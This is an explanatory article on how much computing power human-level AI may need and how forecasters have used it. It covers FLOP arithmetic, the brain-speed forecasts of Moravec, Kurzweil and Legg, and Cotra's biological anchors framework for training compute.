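# Compute as a bottleneck for human-level AI: brain-based estimates and their use in forecasts

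## What is being asked, and the quantities involved

Computing power, or *compute*, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence. Since the 1970s, people have tried to forecast human-level AI by asking how much compute it needs and when that much will be available. Most have used the human brain as their reference point because it is the one system that already does what human-level AI would have to do. The best-known early forecasts came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who asked when available hardware would match the brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead asked when a developer could afford the compute to *train* an AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

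This literature often conflates whether a shortage of computing power stands between today's systems and human-level AI with whether anyone knows how much computing power would be enough. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Someone can believe that hardware is the obstacle and that nobody knows how much more is needed, or that hardware has been good enough for years and researchers still lack a necessary idea.

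Compute gets this much attention partly because it is easy to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes in its summary of Cotra's forecast that arithmetic operations have a standard unit, while "data" and "algorithms" have none. An input can be easy to measure without being the scarce one, however. A stronger reason, also given in the summary, is that many of the methods behind modern AI had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers got more compute.

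### FLOP and FLOP/s

A FLOP is one floating point operation: a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on two numbers in a format akin to scientific notation. FLOP measure the total amount of computation, and FLOP/s (floating point operations per second) measures its speed. A machine that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day, which is 86,400 seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Confusing the two units can cause an error of many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They are easy to confuse because "FLOPs" is usually the plural and "FLOPS" usually the speed.

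Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, put Nvidia's V100, a chip that then cost about $10,000, at up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's later H800 peaks at almost exactly 10¹⁵ in 16-bit arithmetic, so the machine in the example above is roughly equivalent to one modern chip. In practice, chips run below their peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that they deliver only 15 to 35% of it during the main phase of training.

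### Running, training and research

Compute can limit AI in three ways. *Running compute* is the FLOP/s that a finished system needs to work at human speed. *Training compute* is the total FLOP used to produce the system by learning from data. *Research compute* is the compute developers use for experiments to find better methods.

Carlsmith's best guess is that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, but this covers only the compute needed to run such a system. He says the hardware to run it could be available even if the resources to train it are far from sufficient, because training a system requires running it many times. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 5 million games.

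For language models a short rule gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula 6ND for training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six by counting the operations per token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Together, the two passes take about 6N operations per token.

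GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

Many newer models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. For these models, N in the rule has to be the number of active parameters, as in the comparison of open models in *UberWeb* (2026). DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that only 49 billion are active and that the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The rule then gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would overestimate the compute by a factor of 33.

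6ND also undercounts compute for long inputs. Kaplan and colleagues dropped a term for the compute used to relate each token to the ones before it, which was small for their inputs of 1,024 tokens. In their formula, the ratio of the dropped term to the part they kept is the input length divided by twelve times the model's width. In a model as wide as Meta's Llama 3 405B (16,384), the two are equal at about 197,000 tokens, and some models now accept a million. The DeepSeek figure also covers only the main training phase. Developers then train the model further on its own attempts at tasks, and generating those attempts uses compute that 6ND doesn't count.

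Training a model takes far more computation than running it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter model. By the rule above, running it takes only the forward pass, 2N, or about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A person reads three or four words a second, or about five tokens, so the model needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s to keep pace with a human reader. Counting arithmetic alone, the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s machine could run a couple of hundred copies at once, but it would need about 1,200 years to train one.

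By the same numbers, hardware fast enough to train that model in 90 days could then run about 1.2 million copies of it at reading speed. So if training is the bottleneck for human-level AI, the first developer to train such a system will probably have enough compute to run it.

Research compute is harder to measure from outside because developers seldom publish it. Denain and Wu estimated it for three companies by comparing the cost of the final training runs of released models with total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other work. Final runs would make up a larger share of actual FLOP than of spending, since experiments use chips less efficiently. The sample is small, but final runs were a minority of spending at all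 three companies, whose budgets were $5 billion, around $141 million and around $216 million. A model's published training compute is therefore a poor guide to the compute it took to learn how to build it.

Training, research and serving customers all draw on one stock of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for serving customers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats training compute, experimental compute and the compute for running AI systems that help with research as separate possible bottlenecks, so having enough of one does not guarantee having enough of another.

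### Hardware, software and effective compute

How many FLOP a developer can put into a training run depends on the chips, the money and the length of the run. Llama 3's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would take about 43 million chip-hours and cost about $85 million on H800 chips running at 25% of peak and costing $2 an hour each, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu use. With 20,000 chips, the run would last three months.

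Software includes algorithms, data and training methods, and improving it lets a developer reach the same result with fewer FLOP. We therefore can't say how much compute human-level AI needs without specifying the software. Cotra asks how much it would need with the algorithms of 2020, then assumes the requirement falls as methods improve.

*Effective compute* puts both sides into one number. It is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, offer an example for the largest AI experiments between 2012 and 2018:

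- Physical compute grew 300,000-fold, and each FLOP did the work of 25.
- Effective compute therefore grew 300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million-fold.

A developer using only the methods of 2012 would have needed 7.5 million times the compute of 2012 to match the results of 2018.

Both factors in that example are uncertain. The 25 comes from a single task, sorting photographs into categories at a fixed accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown themselves call this part of their paper speculative. Epoch AI later found the 300,000-fold trend too steep. More generally, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes effective compute as a relative metric, which is meaningful only against a reference level of performance on a particular measure and is harder to measure than plain training compute. The gain from a better algorithm can also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*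 (2025) therefore treats the gain as a function of compute, and warns that a single multiplier can create misleading trends. If a new method saves a factor of 2 in a small experiment and a factor of 20 in a large one, no single number describes the gain. A later section covers how fast algorithms have improved.

### Enough is not the same as required

Most brain-based figures are estimates of how much compute would be enough for human-level AI. Readers often mistake them for estimates of the minimum it requires, which is a much stronger claim.

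Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between a sufficient amount and a necessary one. Suppose you want to build a bridge across the local river, and the only such bridge you know of contains 100,000 bricks. You can conclude that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a bridge might need fewer, since the builders of that one may have been wasteful. To prove that 100,000 are necessary, you would have to rule out every possible design that uses fewer, including designs nobody has thought of.

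The brain could easily use more computation than human-level intelligence requires. It had to fit into a skull, grow from a genome and run on about 20 watts, and it evolved through changes to earlier brains, never through a redesign from scratch. On the other hand, as much compute as the brain uses would be enough only with the right software, which may be very hard to create.

A forecaster who treats a sufficient amount of compute as the requirement may predict human-level AI too late, since a system that needs less could be built first, and one who overlooks the need for suitable software may predict it far too early. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If nobody has built human-level AI with that much compute, then it was not enough with the methods Grok 4's developers used, but it might still be ample with better ones.

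### The milestones

Forecasts that appear to disagree about dates sometimes disagree about what they are dating.

Here, *human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Carlsmith uses a slightly stricter standard, asking what would be enough for any cognitive task the brain can perform. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed definition. Most people who use the term mean a system about as capable as a person across a very wide range of tasks. However, some compare it with an ordinary adult and others with the best experts in every field, and forecasts for the two can differ by many years.

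Cotra's milestone is *transformative AI*, which she defines by its consequences, as AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her compute estimate covers one way to reach it, which is to train a single model and then run many copies. Transformative AI and human-level AI could arrive at different times. A system that automated most scientific research might transform the world while still being very bad at much ordinary office work, and a system with every human ability might change very little if an hour of its work cost more than an hour of a person's.

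Some definitions of AI milestones include cost. Cunningham and colleagues count research as automatable once AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost", so whether AI meets their definition depends partly on how much compute it needs to run.

### What a count of operations leaves out

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and in a large system it also has to send results to thousands of other processors. *Transformative AI and Compute* divides computation into logic, memory and interconnect, each of which affects how well the others perform, but FLOP counts measure only the logic.

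This omission matters in practice. Nvidia's H800 has the same peak FLOP/s as its H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips, so Denain and Wu lowered their assumed utilisation. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that, for inputs of a million tokens, the new model uses 27% of the FLOP per token that the company's previous model used, and 10% of the memory for what it has already read. A forecaster who looked only at FLOP would miss the larger saving. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so something besides arithmetic must have improved.

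How much chip time a FLOP takes depends on the precision of the numbers. Chips do more operations per second when the numbers have fewer digits, so a FLOP at 8-bit precision takes less time than one at 16-bit.

There is still a decent case for using FLOP as the common unit. Hernandez and Brown wrote in 2020 that arithmetic, rather than memory or communication, typically limited their own research. Carlsmith chose FLOP/s because training costs depend on it so directly, though he called the focus narrow. But a machine that matches a brain in FLOP/s may not match it in other respects, such as memory or communication.

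### The main views

Those who follow Moravec and Kurzweil hold that human-level AI will arrive around when affordable computers match the brain's speed. Cotra's approach treats training compute as what determines the date, and bases its guesses about the amount needed on biology. Other writers hold that the obstacle is missing algorithms, so hardware estimates can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Some hold that it needs far more computation than anyone will be able to supply.

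## The view that human-level AI arrives when computers match the brain's speed

Alan Turing made an early estimate of this kind in 1950, though he measured the brain's storage rather than its speed. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the paper that introduced what became the Turing test, he reported estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits and favoured the low end. He thought that by about 2000 a machine storing 10⁹ digits would do well enough at the test that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. He expected engineers to supply the hardware and thought the main problem would be programming. He estimated that about sixty people, working at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, might write the program in fifty years.

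Hans Moravec thought hardware was the main problem. In the early 1970s he worked on computer vision with a PDP-10 mainframe, which was far too slow to process stereo images in real time. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976), he estimated in two ways that a human nervous system had about a million times the computing power of such a machine. For vision, he estimated that the brain performs 10 billion simple operations on single image points each second, while a PDP-10 managed about 6,000. For the whole brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second. He expected computing to become a thousand times cheaper in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a brain around 1986.

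### The retina calculation

For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec made a new estimate based on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood its function better than that of most of the brain, and robot vision programs did similar work, so he could estimate how much computing was needed to match a particular piece of nervous tissue. Moravec (1998), *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a later version of the estimate. It measures speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one basic step of a general-purpose computer.

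1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. At ten images a second, that makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 10 million = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If all brain tissue does as much computing for its size, the whole brain is worth 10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

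The third step is the weakest. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³, but later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. His 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, and scaling by those counts would yield only 10¹². So the choice between neurons and volume can change the estimate by a factor of 100, even assuming the rest of the brain works like a retina (a later section covers criticism of that assumption).

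Moravec also had in mind efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, rather than a simulation of the brain. His figure allows each neuron 1,000 instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in that second.

Moravec checked his brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers spend about 16,000 instructions on each position. At chess, Deep Blue therefore matched an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with one-thirtieth efficiency. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency,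 and one three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

### Kurzweil's and Legg's versions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second at each connection. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020, and computers to pass credible versions of the Turing test by 2029. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly combined estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

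Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, held this view only in part. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), he wrote that he had been predicting for ten years that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. He now gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the mean and 2018 to 2036 as his 90% range. He extrapolated the speed of supercomputers but gave no figure for the speed of the brain. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

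None of them claimed that speed alone would make a computer intelligent. Kurzweil expected human-level AI nine years after the hardware. Moravec expected home computers to match the brain's speed before 2030, and in a December 1999 article for *Scientific American* he predicted a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040.

### Why they expected software to follow

Moravec expected advances in software to follow advances in hardware because he thought they had done so throughout the history of AI. By his account, general computer power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but the computer running a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Funding fell and the number of research groups grew, so laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A 1-MIPS machine cost millions of dollars in the 1960s and about $10,000 by the mid-1980s. After 1990, the power available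 to each program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998.

Over the same period, programs began to do tasks that researchers had failed to automate for decades, often by different methods. At around 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using hand-built feature detectors. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992, Carnegie Mellon's speech recognition program Sphinx II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry. It learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. Hand-crafted code had worked best on 1-MIPS machines, but Moravec argued that learning works better for these larger programs because they have too many parameters for programmers to adjust by hand.

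Chess works as a rough control group because it largely escaped the thirty-year standstill. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily from terrible play in the 1950s to beating Kasparov. This suggests that the other fields were short of computing power, though extra speed may help more in chess, which has fixed rules and a clear winner, than in vision or language. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) wrote that Moravec's article had made him seriously consider becoming much more hopeful about AI timescales, but that its major flaw was failing to anticipate objections.

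Moravec had explained in 1976 how faster machines could lead to better software. He argued that researchers who are short of computing power look for efficient methods even where there is no evidence that any exist. With more power, they can run several wasteful methods, compare the results and improve the best one. He compared this to flight, where even a shingle will fly with enough engine power, and people refine wings more easily once they have some experience with bad aeroplanes. Although Legg thought hardware was no longer the obstacle, he similarly wrote in 2009 that more computing power helps in the search for algorithms and lets researchers use less efficient ones.

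### Why the machines had to be cheap

By 1998 the largest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He expected humanlike machines to come later, because a $20 million computer has better uses, such as physical simulations, than doing one person's work when millions of people can do it. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Research also depended on cheap machines, since few AI researchers could get time on a supercomputer.

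This reasoning works for the cost of running a system, if each artificial mind needs its own machine. It works less well for the cost of developing one, because a developer can spread that cost over many copies. Moravec expected manufacturers to do the learning on large factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, and copy the results into many robots. But his date depends only on the price of the robot's computer. Developers have since spent far more than $20 million on single training runs, such as the one for Llama 3.

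### How the hardware forecasts did

| Forecast | Speed and price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² per second for $1 million by about 1986 | About $10 billion at mid-1980s workstation prices |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $10 million before 2010 | About $6 million in 2004 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for about $1,000 before 2030 | About 8 × 10¹³ for $1,600 in 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2020 | About 10¹⁴ for $10,000 in 2020 |
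| Legg, 2009 | 10¹⁸ in the fastest supercomputer by 2020 | About 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2020 |

These comparisons are rough. Moravec counted general-purpose instructions, while the recent figures are peak rates for arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel.

Moravec's later forecasts did well. The 2004 machine was a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech, and Moravec himself reported its cost and speed. *Mind Children* also predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by 2030. According to Legg, a PC with two high-end graphics cards already ran at about that speed by 2009. The 2022 entry is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, which came within about a factor of two of the 1998 target eight years before the target date.

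Moravec's 1976 forecast missed by a factor of about 10,000, a gap too large to be explained by the screens and disks included in workstation prices. He had assumed that the microprocessor boom would make computing 100 times cheaper in five years, whereas his later forecasts extended longer trends. Kurzweil's price forecast missed by a factor of about 2,000 for the chip in the table, and by about 400 at the RTX 4090's price. Legg's forecast was about two years early, since Frontier became the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ on the standard benchmark in 2022.

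### How the AI dates did

Later accounts are imprecise about some of the dates predicted for AI itself. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach various milestones, Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010 and in 1999 revised this to 2040, while Kurzweil and Legg each predicted in about 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

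The 2010 date in *Mind Children* was for hardware, since the book predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would be fast enough before then. It expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038, so the *Scientific American* article's date of 2040 was hardly a change. The summary also leaves out Moravec's earliest dates. The 1976 essay put human equivalence "within reach" in ten years, and *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* said it might come "perhaps by the next decade". Those predictions were wrong, although Moravec recalled in 2004 that he had thought such a schedule would require an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose argument a later section covers, has used Moravec as a warning against this whole way of forecasting.

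Kurzweil's 2029 date matches the one in his 1999 book. The AI Futures Project says Legg has given a 50% chance by 2028 since 2001, but his 2009 post gives 2025 as his long-standing date and 2028 as the mean of a distribution he had only just worked out. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds by 2028 for an AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected AI that covers the full range of human cognition three to six years later.

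The AI Futures Project calls the method's track record "surprisingly good" compared with what the forecasters' contemporaries would probably have said. That may prove right, but it is early to say so, because the predicted dates of 2028, 2029 and 2040 are still in the future, and the dates that have passed, from the 1970s, were wrong.

### Running a mind and producing one

The main objection is that a fast enough computer won't produce human-level AI unless someone knows what program to run on it. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, raised this objection as soon as Moravec's essay appeared. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought existing computers could achieve it if someone programmed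 them well enough. He conceded, however, that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

McCarthy also proposed a test of this view. If computers lacked only speed, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one image as fully as the human visual system does, and he had already used several times that much computer time.

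This is a good objection to the claim that researchers already knew how to do it, and McCarthy flatly rejected Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems existed. The objection is weaker against the argument about experiments, because someone looking for the right program has to try many wrong ones, and at 44 hours an image, a thousand trials would take five years.

Moravec also replied in *Ripples and Puddles* that the view that hardware is sufficient and only concepts are missing can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough on its own to overwhelm the computers of the time.

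Kurzweil answered that engineers could copy the brain. He expected scanners to become good enough to reveal how its regions work, and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he argued that the design can't be hopelessly complicated, because the human genome compresses to some tens of millions of bytes. Moravec had argued similarly that a few billion bits of genome can't specify the links of 100 billion neurons one by one, so the brain must consist largely of regular structures that learning then shapes. Both arguments limit how long a description of the brain needs to be, but they don't show that anyone can find it quickly, since a short program can be very hard to discover. In 2009 Legg, who followed neuroscience closely, doubted that research on the cortex would help AI developers much for at least five years, and looked to machine learning instead.

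Moravec wrote in *Scientific American* that if he was wrong, people would eventually find particular skills that robots lacked even when they had enough computing power. A forecast in the same article comes close to such a test. He thought that by 2010 there might be human-sized robots, with lizard-like minds running at 5,000 MIPS, that could do almost any simple chore. By Legg's figures, a 2009 PC with two graphics cards was about 2,000 times faster than that, but nobody was selling such a robot. Either a lizard's abilities take far more computing than Moravec estimated, or developing the software for them required more than fast, cheap computers.

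## The view that training compute sets the date: Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil asked when people could afford a computer as fast as a brain. Ajeya Cotra thought that most of the cost lay in finding the right program to run on it. In an interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan, 2021), she said that forecasts like theirs had tended to place AGI between 2010 and 2030. She thought they gave the 2020s too much probability because they underestimated how hard it is to find that program. Developers of machine learning systems find it by training, so she estimated the cost of the training run instead of the cost of the finished system.

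Cotra (2020) forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. She circulated the report as a draft and called its estimates "very much in flux" in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*. It became influential anyway. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a survey about whose views people defer to on AI timelines, in which only "inside view" came up more often than Cotra's report.

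### From running a brain to training one

Cotra made her milestone more precise by requiring a tenfold rise in economic growth, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She imagined a "virtual human" that does remote work as well, as fast and as cheaply as a person. She thought many copies of it would be enough to transform the economy, but that something far less capable would not be. She estimated the training compute for a model slightly less capable than a virtual human.

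The date when a developer can afford to train such a model is a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. Transformative AI could come earlier if several specialised systems together transform the economy before anyone can train a single model to do it. It could also come later, because developers might have enough compute but lack the data or simulated environments for training.

Filan asked Cotra why she looked to biology instead of listing what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and today, and extending the line. She answered that nobody agrees on what the vertical axis should measure. Some people had told her that AI has automated 0.1% of jobs and so has a thousand years to go. Others said that it has already solved vision, hearing, movement and language, and that putting them together will take only a few years. Compute at least has a defined unit, the FLOP. When Filan suggested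 that the unit might bring false precision, she replied that her uncertainty really did run from about 10 years to 80, rather than from one year to a thousand.

This is only half convincing. Forecasters can use the unit to measure a training run, but they still have to decide which biological process the run resembles, and Cotra's anchors for that process differ by a factor of about 10¹³.

### Why the algorithms of 2020

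The amount of compute required depends on the software, so Cotra assumes software that researchers could design in two to five years using the architectures and algorithms of 2020. This lets her extrapolate from models that existed when she wrote, such as GPT-3, and account for later improvements in methods separately.

Cotra's estimate assumes the methods of 2020. Nobody will ever carry out the training run it describes, because those methods will be long out of date by the time a developer can afford a run of, say, 10³⁴ FLOP. If a later run produces transformative AI with less compute than she estimated, that is evidence against her estimate only if a gap remains after correcting for the better methods.

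### The formula

For four of the six anchors, Cotra uses one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation the model does per subjective second. A subjective second is the time in which the model handles as much material as a person handles in one second, or three to four words for a model that reads.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds in one data point.
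- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points.

To get F, Cotra starts with the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. She divides by ten because the model needn't do everything a brain does, then multiplies by about a hundred because human designs tend to be worse than evolved ones. Eyes, for example, have more pixels than cameras and take less energy to make. The result is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second.

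Cotra derives the number of parameters, P, from F, the FLOP the model performs per second. Typical neural networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thinks a transformative model would have to process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. Each parameter then accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP a second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses (connections between neurons) in a human brain.

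In a worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which come from the second part of her report. An exponent of 0.8 means that a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data. With her central values, the calculation goes like this:

1. P^α = (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹¹.
2. Multiplying by K gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or about two per parameter.
3. Multiplying by F gives 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon length.
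4. A horizon of 32 seconds then gives 2 × 10³² FLOP, one of 8.8 hours gives 2 × 10³⁵, and one of a year gives 2 × 10³⁸.

Those three horizons are the midpoints of Cotra's short, medium and long categories. Her own medians for the categories are lower than the results of multiplying the central values, by factors of about 20, 7 and 2. She used a probability distribution for each term, which can give a different answer. Her medians are also only approximate, since each is about 3,000 times the previous one, although the horizons increase by a factor of 1,000.

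Research after 2020 changed the data term. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the results known as Chinchilla, after the language model they trained. *Direct Approach*, an Epoch AI paper on estimating training compute, gives the form of their law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. Because a and b turned out to be close, developers get the most from their compute by increasing parameters and data in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Applying this ratio to Cotra's model gives 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about nine times as many as before.

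The Chinchilla results let developers train better models with the same compute, yet they raise Cotra's estimate. She sets the model's size by comparing it with the brain, so the finding that smaller models do well on more data adds to the data her model must process without making the model smaller. The effect is modest compared with the uncertainty about horizon length, and her range for α already included values of 1 and above.

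### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts text can get feedback after every word. A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, may get feedback only at the end of a ten-minute game. A student may work on a hard textbook problem for an hour before looking up the answer. In natural selection, feedback can take an animal's whole life, because the test is whether it reproduces.

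Training compute is proportional to H, and Cotra found every value of H from one second to several years plausible. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

Cotra explained to Filan that a long horizon is different from a noisy signal. Suppose a developer trains a model to label photographs but gives it feedback on only half of its labels. The model will need more photographs, but it can process them in parallel. A robot that is learning to make coffee has to walk to the kitchen, boil the water and pour it before anyone can judge the result, however clear the verdict is. Cotra was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but not that their horizons would be similar, because researchers had moved from Atari games with horizons of about seven seconds in 2015 to games with horizons of minutes in 2020.

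Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly AI systems learn. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar trained on 400,000 years of play, while professional players practise for a few years. GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job involving language. A model that transforms the economy would probably have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do. Cotra doubted that anyone would write a learning algorithm that good by hand, since the standard one, stochastic gradient descent, had not become dramatically more efficient in decades of use. Developers would instead have to train a model to become a good learner, an approach called *meta-learning*. Evolution seems to have produced good learners by selecting animals over generations that lasted months or years. Cotra therefore started by assuming that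 it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

Meta-learning had had little success by 2020, and Cotra used her formula to suggest why. She considered a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, with a horizon of one hour, 3 × 10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, which is between a bee and a mouse. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost roughly $200 million, more than such a skill was worth. (Her printed line has 10¹¹ where the number of parameters belongs, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives her answer.)

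She also saw several ways around long horizons. Developers can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as adults praise children for doing homework years before it pays off. They can also train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain those steps together. Skills learned on small problems may carry over to large ones, as the rules of addition do.

Long-horizon skills may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. For example, a game might award a prize for walking left for 10,000 steps. Walking is hard to learn, but the model gets feedback on it at every step. Feedback on the direction comes only after 10,000 steps, but the model needs few examples to learn to go left. If 99% of the data points have a horizon of one step and 1% have a horizon of 10,000, the average horizon is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 101 steps.

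That average depends heavily on how quickly the need for long examples falls off. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the data goes to horizons of one second, the same fraction of the remainder to ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if q = 0.8 and 4.4 years if q = 0.2, a change that multiplies the compute needed for training by about 150,000. Nobody had measured q, and Cotra noted that different intuitions about this mixture seemed to explain much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she talked to.

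### The six anchors

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | Brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
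| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | | 10% |

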